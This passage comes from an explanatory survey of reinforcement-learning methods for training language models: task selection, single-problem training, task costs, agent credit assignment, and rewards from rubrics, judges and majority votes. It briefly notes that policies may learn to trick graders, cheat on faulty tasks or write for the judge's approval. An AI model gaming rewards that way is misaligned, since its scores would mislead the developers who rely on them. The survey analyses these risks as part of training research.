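Measuring pass rates also takes rollouts, and Yu and colleagues describe several ways to use fewer. SPEED-RL makes a few attempts at each problem, then uses its remaining rollouts on the moderately difficult ones. GRESO skips problems that it predicts will produce identical rewards, and DOTS estimates a problem's difficulty from similar problems. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on the most useful problems may weaken learning on rare ones.

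Selecting problems from a fixed set stops helping once the policy has mastered everything useful in it. *FRONTIER LEARNING* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the settings of puzzle generators during training. It scores each combination of settings by averaging 1 − s over the problems generated, where s is the policy's success rate on a problem, and counts problems the policy never solves as 0. A high score means that the policy can solve many of the problems, but unreliably. The system trains the policy more often on high-scoring combinations and makes small changes to them, such as adding another die to a probability problem.

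On the dice problems, accuracy after 500 training steps was 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the best method that used a fixed set of difficulty levels. A method that discards groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, reached 25.4% with the same number of rollouts. Most of the improvement came from the small changes to the settings, and without them accuracy was 33.5%. The gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 45.2% compared with 41.1%, and there was no real difference on the hardest decimal arithmetic problems. The method also requires a generator with adjustable settings, which most real tasks don't have.

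### How many problems are needed

Wang and colleagues also tried training on a single problem. They trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much its success rate on each one varied during training. Then they started again from the original model and trained it on one problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch. The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Solving it requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key has 12.8.

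The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the sail problem alone and after training on all 1,209.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
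| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on 1,209 for the two Qwen models that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics. Within 100 training steps, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the later improvement to a bonus for varied output, which kept the model trying different approaches.

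When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on the sail problem alone, rewarding any readable answer brought it to 65.4% on MATH500, and rewarding only the correct answer brought it to 72.8%. So about 80% of the gain could have come from presenting answers properly, which a single problem is enough to practice. The remaining 7.4 points suggest that the model also got better at using mathematics it had already learned.

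Training on one problem still took a lot of computing power. At 1,024 rollouts a step, the model attempted the sail problem about 1.6 million times before reaching its best average score. Wang and colleagues also used a training run on the full set to choose that problem, although nearly every problem they tried added close to 30 points or more on MATH500. They reported results from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

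*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea beyond mathematics. It reports that training on a single synthetic problem combining several sciences worked better than training on larger datasets across a range of reasoning benchmarks.

More problems help when the model has more to learn. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate a computer on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks. The larger sets gave better scores throughout training, and the run with 12,000 tasks showed no sign of leveling off.

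The number also depends on what the model first learned from examples. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a database of linked facts, using imitation first and then reinforcement learning. With 2,700 questions, the model scored 79.1% after imitation, and reinforcement learning added 7.8 points. With 8,700 questions, it scored 86.3% after imitation, and reinforcement learning added only 2.4 points. Roughly tripling the number of questions raised the final score by less than 2 points.

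### What tasks cost

Companies now build training tasks and sell them to AI laboratories. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases of $20,000 for complex software work. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

Tasks that involve websites or office software also need an environment. Kourabi and Patel report a price of about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website, and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of Slack, the workplace messaging program. A replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the simple website adds $100 per task and the Slack replica adds $1,500.

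The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Laboratories spend much more on computing power. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

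Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. Their company, Mechanize, sells tasks, so it would benefit if laboratories agreed. They estimate the computing cost of one task as follows:

- A rollout on a difficult task will soon take about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price that xAI charged for Grok 4's output, that costs $7.50.
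- A group of 64 rollouts costs 64 × $7.50 = $480.
- A laboratory uses the same task in about five training runs, so the total is 5 × $480 = $2,400.

They argue that if a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for each task, buying a poor task for $100 to save money makes little sense.

The $2,400 estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes 500,000 tokens per rollout, but rollouts averaged about 100,000 when Erdil and colleagues wrote in August 2025, and at that length a task would cost $480. They also assume 64 rollouts per task, a number they took from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would lower the original estimate to $600. The estimate also uses xAI's price to customers, which may be well above what a laboratory pays to run its own model.

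Training on mathematics is much cheaper. DeepSeek's figures for the R1-Zero run work out to about 4 cents per rollout, or 60 cents for a group of 16. At that price, a lab can afford to waste some rollouts on poor problems.

Even if the $2,400 is right, whether a laboratory should spend a similar amount on the task itself depends on how much better an expensive task is than a cheap one, and Erdil and colleagues give no measurements of this. DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at the prices that Barber and Denain report, but DeepSeek extracted them from GitHub. On the other hand, besides wasting computing power, a faulty task may train the policy to cheat.

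Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that quality was hard to maintain. They most consistently demanded a grader that the policy can't trick, which usually takes many rounds of testing. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck" and said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A researcher worried that contractors might use language models to do the work. Another complained that many of the website replicas on sale were full of bugs and useless for training.

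## Long tasks with tools: software, search and office work

A rollout on the fog problem is a single piece of writing. In a longer task, the model works in cycles, called turns. In each turn it reasons briefly, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that agent rollouts take from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics.

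The training loop is still the same, but each attempt takes much longer, and a single reward now covers far more decisions.

### One software repair from start to finish

Suppose a code repository contains the faulty fog program described earlier, which counts only complete 9-mile stretches, and a user has reported that it wrongly gives 2,048 minutes for a 75-mile city. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 repairs of this general kind. The model had tools to search the repository, read and edit files, run shell commands and submit the result.

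A rollout starts with a fresh copy of the repository as it was before the fix, and a prompt that describes the bug. It might then go like this:

1. The agent searches for "crossing time" and gets a list of matching files.
2. It opens one and finds a division that rounds down.
3. It edits that line.
4. It runs the program for 75 miles and gets 2,133 minutes.
5. It submits the repository.

Real repairs are usually longer. Cui and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns, and the rollouts in one of their training runs averaged 47.

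The verifier then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, such as one checking that 75 miles gives 2,133, fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests check that the repair hasn't broken anything, for example that 72 miles still gives 2,048. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open model, the verifier also tests the submitted change in a separate environment, so nothing else the agent did to its own environment can affect the grade.

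By the end of a rollout, the transcript contains file listings, source code and error messages that the policy didn't write. The policy reads this text as context, but the training program gives it zero weight in the loss and applies the rollout's advantage only to the tokens the policy wrote, meaning its reasoning and commands. Otherwise, the update would also train the policy to produce tool output.

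### Which action earned the reward

Cui and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per task and compared each reward with the average of the other 15. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = +0.80 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 4/15 = −0.27. With only a final reward, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore discourages useful steps in a failed rollout, such as finding the right file or fixing half the bug, as much as the mistake that followed. It also encourages every step in a successful rollout, even if 40 turns were pointless searching.

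Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. On average, training still reinforces useful actions more than others, because they occur more often in successful rollouts. But the difference only shows over many rollouts, and long rollouts take a lot of compute.

Cui and colleagues kept the final reward and added small rewards for progress. They score the state of a repair as

Φ = 0.05 × (relevant files seen) + 0.2 × (failing tests fixed − penalty for broken tests).

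The first two quantities are shares between 0 and 1. The relevant files are known from the training data, for example from the correct fix. A file counts as 0.2 once it appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has read it. The penalty is 0.1 if any working test has broken, plus half the share of working tests that broke. Each action earns the change in Φ that it causes. For a bug with one relevant file, two failing tests and ten working ones, the rewards might be:

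| Action | Φ afterwards | Reward for the action |
|---|---|---|
| A search lists the file | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| The agent reads the file | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| An edit fixes one test and breaks another | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| A second edit fixes everything | 0.25 | +0.13 |

Rereading the file earns no reward, and the penalty for breaking a test cancels the reward for repairing it. Each action also gets some of the credit for later progress, because a good edit usually depends on the search before it.

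These rewards are small compared with the final one, so they matter most on hard tasks, where there are few successes to learn from. For example, in a failed rollout, an edit that makes half the failing tests pass earns +0.10. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeeded, the edit's total is −0.27 + 0.10 = −0.17, and training still discourages it. If only one succeeded, the total is −0.07 + 0.10 = +0.03, and training encourages it.

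Running the tests after every edit could slow the agent down, so Cui and colleagues repeated each edit in a second copy of the repository and tested it there while the agent kept working. This added only about two seconds per rollout.

They tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified |
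|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| Their method without progress rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| Their method | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, since it differs from the last only in the progress rewards. Those rewards added between four and five points on each benchmark and prevented the increase in turns that came with the other kinds of training. The scores are for the best checkpoint of each run, so all are probably a little high. The model also scores far below the largest commercial ones. Cui and colleagues list 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

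A search task has no tests that a program could run halfway through. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by how predictable the right answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of the known answer, given everything the agent has found so far. The remaining gap is the average negative log probability per token, plus a small constant. A call that shrinks the gap from d to d′ receives a reward of ln(d/d′), so halving the gap gives 0.69 and leaving it unchanged gives 0. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, training raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. The baselines are the untrained models, so the gains include any improvement that training on the final reward alone would have produced.

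Other methods give the model more information about its failures. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) resets the repository after a failed repair and lets the agent try again with its failed patch and the test output in the prompt. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a later success doesn't reward the earlier failure. Ordinary GRPO raised the first-attempt score of Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified from 27.9% to 38.9%, and training with retries raised it to 41.7%. With a second attempt after seeing the test output, the untrained model scored 36.3%, the GRPO model 48.5% and the model trained with retries 52.8%. For the untrained and GRPO models, seeing the failure helped less than starting over without it, so using test output well seems to be a skill that needs training. The retries also gave the policy extra practice, which could explain some of its advantage on first attempts.

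Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Error Frontier*, looked for the step where an agent starts to go wrong. Their program picks the five most uncertain decisions in a rollout, samples eight alternatives to each, and selects the decision where the agent most clearly favors a different action from the one it took. The agent then writes a short rule in hindsight, such as checking the requested color before choosing a product, and training moves its predictions toward those it would make if shown the rule. Combined with the usual final reward, this brought Qwen3-4B to 78.0% on a simulated shopping site, 4.3 points above the best other method they report.

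### Partial credit and the small search agents

Developers can also give partial credit for the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model answers questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each search returns five passages. Training used only MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four linked facts. The second search often depends on a name found in the first.

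Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards. The first, exact match, is 1 if the answer matches the reference word for word, apart from details such as punctuation, and 0 otherwise. The second is F1, a measure of word overlap. If the reference is "Leiden University" and the agent answers "University of Leiden", exact match gives 0 but F1 gives 0.8, because two of the answer's three words are in the reference and both reference words are in the answer. The third is F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in the right format.

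They trained the model three times with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table shows the average share of exact matches at the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps.

| Reward | Mean of three seeds | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.092 | – |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249 to 0.301 |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.283 to 0.318 |
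| F1 with a minimum for format | 0.307 | 0.292 to 0.322 |

Training with each of the three rewards roughly tripled the score, so RLVR with a search tool can work on a model this small. Rewarding only exact matches worked worst with every seed, even though the table's scores measure exact matches.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the exact-match reward too often gives a whole group the same score of 0. This is plausible because fewer than 5% of rollouts were exact matches at the start of training, and each group had five rollouts. Even if every question were equally hard, about 0.95^5 = 77% of groups would contain no success and so provide no signal. The researchers didn't record how often this happened or try larger groups, which might also have solved the problem.

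On the questions that need several facts, the exact-match agents also failed to complete 22.8% of their rollouts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents were slightly more accurate than the others. An exact-match reward gives a wrong answer the same 0 as no answer, so it does little to train a model that is usually wrong to stop searching and answer.

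The study covers one model, one training set and three seeds. If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would still come last in all three seeds one time in 27. Jayadas and colleagues chose the checkpoints using the same benchmarks they report. The exact-match reward may just be slower, since its score rose from 0.249 to 0.318 with the one seed that ran for a full pass through the data. They also cite a study of larger models in which F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Partial credit looks most useful when full successes are rare, but it isn't a safe default.

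### Warming up by imitation or distillation

If an agent almost never succeeds, a better starting policy may help more than a finer reward. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.7^10 = 2.8% of rollouts, and a group of eight rollouts has a 20% chance of containing at least one success. If the agent gets each decision right 85% of the time, that chance rises to 83%.

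*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to warm up Qwen3-4B for reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, was the teacher. Each warm-up lasted 40 training steps and was followed by 60 steps of GRPO.

| Preparation | Success on unfamiliar tasks after GRPO |
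|---|---|
| None (100 steps of GRPO) | 86.6% |
| Imitating the teacher's rollouts | 80.3% |
| Imitating only its successful rollouts | 87.8% |
| Learning from the teacher's choices during the student's own rollouts | 96.7% |

Plain imitation was worse than no preparation. The teacher's rollouts mostly show situations the teacher gets into, so the student learns little from them about how to recover from its own mistakes. In the last row, the student acts, and the teacher shows what it would have written at each point, including after errors. After this warm-up, 3% of the student's actions repeated a command that hadn't worked, compared with 10% after plain imitation.

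The advantage was smaller on simulated science experiments, where the average score was 68.2 with the best warm-up and 61.2 with GRPO alone. Both simulations are much simpler than a code repository. The method also needs a teacher that is already better at the task, so it can't help the strongest models in the same way.

### Generated office work

Office tasks are also difficult because the result is often a document that a program can check only partly, and the person who asked for it may change the requirements along the way. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, generated 64,888 environments for such work without needing to buy replicas of office software.

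Three AI agents build each environment. The first creates the files, the tools and a simulated user. The second writes the verifier separately. The third runs the whole environment, tests the verifier on a correct result and on deliberate failures, and sends defects back for repair. If defects remain after a set number of rounds, the system discards the environment.

The simulated user has private goals and can edit the shared files. For example, it might replace the source table after seeing a first analysis, so the agent has to notice the change and redo the work.

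The reward combines a score s from program checks, such as whether the required files exist, with a score c from a language model that judges the content. With equal weights, the reward is √(s × c). A report that passes every program check but gets 0.1 for content earns 0.32, while an ordinary average would give it 0.55. If either score is 0, so is the reward. The formula makes it harder to earn a high reward with a well-formatted but empty document, though the content score still depends on a model's judgment.

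Zou and colleagues first fine-tuned three Qwen models on 17,312 selected rollouts, then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) in 2,873 of the environments, or 4%. Average scores on six benchmarks rose by 8.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 27-billion and 4.1 for the 35-billion. Of the 18 individual scores, 17 improved and one fell by half a point. The gains are for both stages together, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

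### When rollouts take hours

Long tasks also make it hard to keep the chips busy. When Reflection AI trained the part of Beam that specializes in agent work, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In one of every five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

In the simple version of the loop, every rollout in a batch must finish before the policy can be updated. With 512 rollouts per batch, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, at least one would almost certainly take over an hour. A chip that finished its work in 12 minutes would then be idle for at least 48 minutes.

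Asynchronous training removes the wait by having one set of chips generate rollouts continuously while another updates the policy with whichever groups of rollouts are ready. Reflection AI sends the new parameters to the chips generating rollouts after every update, even in the middle of a rollout, so a repair may begin under one version of the policy and finish under a later one.

The drawback is that the policy learns from text that older versions of itself wrote. In Reflection AI's run, the tokens were on average five versions old. The clipped ratio in PPO and GRPO is meant to handle this mismatch, but it works best when the difference is small. Reflection AI therefore also tried to reduce other differences between generation and training. For example, it recorded which experts the model used for each token and reused them in the update, as Alibaba's Qwen team had done before GSPO.

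It also set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it. Deadlines limit how old the data can get, but if they are too short, they remove the rollouts the policy needs to learn long tasks.

With this system, Reflection AI generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Beam's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run, when the company also added harder programming tasks. Its score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while it was training on no search tasks, so some of what an agent learns from one kind of work seems to carry over to another.

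## Rewards when there is no exact check: ordinary text, rubrics and model judges

In Cowork-Gym's office tasks, a language model supplied half of the reward, because no program can check whether a report makes sense. Most written work has the same problem, so training on it requires another source of reward. Researchers have tried using existing human-written text, reference answers, lists of criteria that a model applies, and the policy's own confidence.

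### Ordinary text as the answer key

Any document can be used to check predictions, because it shows what its author wrote next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, bases its reward on this check. The policy reads part of a document, reasons about how it continues and predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. On a page with the fog problem's solution, the policy might read as far as "8 × 256 =", do the multiplication and earn the reward for predicting "2,048".

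Most tokens take no thought to predict, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to pick out the hard ones. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, then tested it on three sets of tokens from problems it hadn't seen. On the easiest set, the original model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without reasoning, and the trained model predicted 45.1% correctly after reasoning. On the hardest set, the figures were 20.4% and 23.8%.

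Nvidia's version gives partial credit. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward as

r = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far).

Here p is the policy's probability after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the policy that doesn't reason. If the copy gives "2,048" a probability of 20% and reasoning raises it to 80%, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If reasoning lowers it to 10%, the reward is −0.69. Since every attempt gets a graded score, there is no need to filter out easy tokens.

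In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent, 2025), the policy predicts a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A second language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real text. An earlier version required the prediction to match a single sentence, which worked poorly because some sentences contained only a formula while others solved a whole subproblem.

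| | Microsoft | Nvidia | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy predicts | A hard token in a mathematics solution | One random token per document | A sentence |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match | Rise in log probability | 1 if a judge finds the same meaning |
| Attempts per prediction | 8 | 16 | 8, each with a call to the judge |
| Result | 56.3% on difficult reasoning questions | 43.4% on mathematics and science | 64.8% on MMLU-Pro |
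| Plain next-token training | 10.7% | 38.0% with equal computing power | Not tested (59.7% before this stage) |

Microsoft's comparison probably overstates the benefit of its method. The model scored 51.2% before either kind of training, so plain training greatly lowered its score, perhaps because training on short published solutions taught it to stop reasoning at length. Tencent's gain could come partly from the text itself, which included selected mathematics questions with answers.

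Nvidia's experiment with RLP is the best evidence that a model can learn more from the same text by reasoning about it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, on 170 million tokens of reasoning-heavy text. Plain training on the same text brought the average score to only 35.0%. Plain training on 6 billion tokens took as much computing power as RLP and reached 38.0%, so the model learned more with RLP from a thirty-fifth of the text. RLP also worked on academic papers, where the score was 41.7%.

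This saves text by using about 35 times as much computing power on each token. The model had already been through ordinary pretraining, so it doesn't follow that a developer could pretrain on a thirty-fifth of the usual text. RLP trains the model only on its reasoning tokens, never directly on the tokens in the document, so it should be better at teaching a model to use what it knows than at teaching it new facts.

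Much of the advantage also disappears after later training. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model averaged 61.3% with RLP, compared with 42.8% for a version trained on slightly more text without RLP. After both went through the same fine-tuning and RLVR, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Tencent's lead on AIME 2024 also fell after RLVR, from 6.6 points to 2.3. These methods probably teach models, in part, to reason before answering, which the later stages teach anyway.

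### Reference answers and human examples

Web text rarely answers the question a developer wants to train on, but an expert can write an answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a reward model to score the policy's answer against the expert's. This extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and programming, but the reward model can make mistakes.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses no separate model. In its method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then computes the probability that the policy would give the reference answer next and uses it as the reward. Suppose the reference answer is 2,048 and, after a chain of reasoning, the policy would give that answer 70% of the time. An exact matcher would give a reward of 1 or 0, depending on which answer the policy sampled, averaging 0.7. VeriFree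 gives 0.7 every time. When there is only one correct answer, both methods therefore train toward the same goal, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy.

Longer answers are harder to score, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a reference answer has five tokens. The policy gives four of them a probability of 90% each, but gives the fifth only 1% because it would have used a synonym. The product is 0.9⁴ × 0.01 = 0.007, almost the same as for a wrong answer. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the mean of the five probabilities, which is 0.72. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), so the policy gets little reward for an answer it could have guessed.

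Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, this mean probability agreed with human graders much better than either kind of verifier did. It ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the model-based verifier and 61% for the rule-based one. But it still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

The reward also depends on the policy already giving the reference answer a reasonable probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that VeriFree provides no learning signal if that probability starts close to zero. Using the log probability as the reward helps, because if better reasoning raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log probability rises by 2.3, while the probability itself rises by only 0.0009.

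Human examples can also show how to do a task, even when a program can already check the result. The faulty fog program needs a change to one line, but a policy that learns only from tests may rewrite the whole program. Both repairs pass, and most programmers would rather review the first. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two kinds of information in one reward:

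r = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D.

D is the probability that a person wrote the answer, as estimated by a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell human work from the policy's. If the one-line repair gets D = 0.6 and the rewrite gets 0.1, those are their rewards. A repair that fails the tests gets 0 however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognize a trick the policy overuses.

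Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 programs with human fixes. After training, it fixed 65% of bugs, up from 50%, which is about as many as with RLVR alone. Its edits were about as small as people's, whereas RLVR alone produced large rewrites even though the prompt told the model not to rewrite everything.

The method's main weakness is that D measures resemblance rather than quality. When Damani and colleagues used D as the only reward, the edits stayed small but the model didn't fix more bugs. A good repair that no person would have thought of could also get a low D. The method also needs tens of thousands of human examples, so it runs into some of the data scarcity that RLVR was supposed to avoid.

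### Rubrics

For a medical question, several different answers may be good, and a single answer may be partly right. A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, had a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is

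r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

An exact check is the special case with only one criterion.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 for safety. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, using the weights from the experiments. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the patient's blood values. Answer B reports the blood values correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq.

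| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |
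| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 |

The rubric ranks the answers correctly, but B still gets 0.38 for recommending five times the reference dose. A lenient judge might also credit B for showing its steps, which would raise its score to 0.51. GRPO compares each rollout only with others in the same group, so B would get a positive advantage if the others made the same mistake and presented it less well. Developers could prevent this by giving 0 to any answer that fails an essential criterion, but then more groups would have no signal.

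Splitting a judgment into separate criteria makes it less noisy. Dash and colleagues show that if a judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of an average over K criteria is at most 1/(4K). With eight criteria, the standard deviation is at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict. The benefit is smaller when errors tend to occur together, and partial credit for incomplete answers can cancel it.

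Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the three rubric runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. In their main experiments, this worked better than adding up scores for each criterion with fixed weights.

| Training | Score on HealthBench |
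|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubrics added 12 points over a simple score from 1 to 10, but showing the judge a reference answer added nearly 8 of those points by itself. Rubrics seem to work mainly by passing expert knowledge to the judge. A model can write them as well as physicians can if it starts from an expert's answer.

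The scores may be too favorable, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the final test. A policy could score higher just by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. A multiple-choice science test offers more independent evidence. On that test, training with rubrics did up to 7% better in relative terms than training with the simple score, compared with up to 31% better on HealthBench, so some of the improvement is probably real.

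Rubrics can also supplement an exact check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one experiment in which combining program checks on closed questions with rubrics on open ones worked better than using either alone. In another, rubrics penalized faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer.

### Finer scores from a judge

A judge that gives whole-number scores often can't separate two good attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When all the attempts in a group get the same score, GRPO has no signal to learn from.

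Their remedy uses information that the judge already produces. Before a judge writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible score. Suppose it gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 15, and gives another a 60% chance of a 14 and a 40% chance of a 10. An ordinary judge gives both 14. Kwok and colleagues use the averages, 14.4 and 12.4, and then average again over several criteria and repeated readings:

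R = average over criteria and readings of Σ (probability of score g) × g.

With this method as the reward, the language model Qwen3-8B learned from a set of mathematics problems about 1.1 times as efficiently as with ordinary rewards. The gain was larger in simulated robotics, at about 1.8 times. Exact checks already work well in mathematics, so we can infer little from the mathematics result about how useful the method would be in fields without such checks.

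### Majority votes

A model can also be trained without any outside information about the answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that one and 0 otherwise. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained on the test questions, without the answers.

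Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Related Qwen models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, so the gain from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME by a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason is more convincing.

These gains are surprising because the majority is often wrong on hard problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that even a wrong majority answer correctly gives most wrong answers a 0. At the start of training on AIME, the majority was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. That 92% is weak evidence that the rewards were useful, though. Only about 13% of the rollouts were correct, so giving every rollout a 0 would have made about 87% of the rewards right but taught the policy nothing, because it learns from which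 rollouts get a 1.

If the wrong rollouts get them, training reinforces the mistake, as with R-Zero's answer keys. This can happen quickly. Suppose a policy answers the fog problem with 2,304 half the time, the correct 2,048 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time. In the simplified policy used earlier to explain entropy collapse, with one adjustable score per response, repeated updates have this effect:

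| Updates | 2,304 (wrong) | 2,048 (right) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 2 | 68% | 19% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% | 11% |

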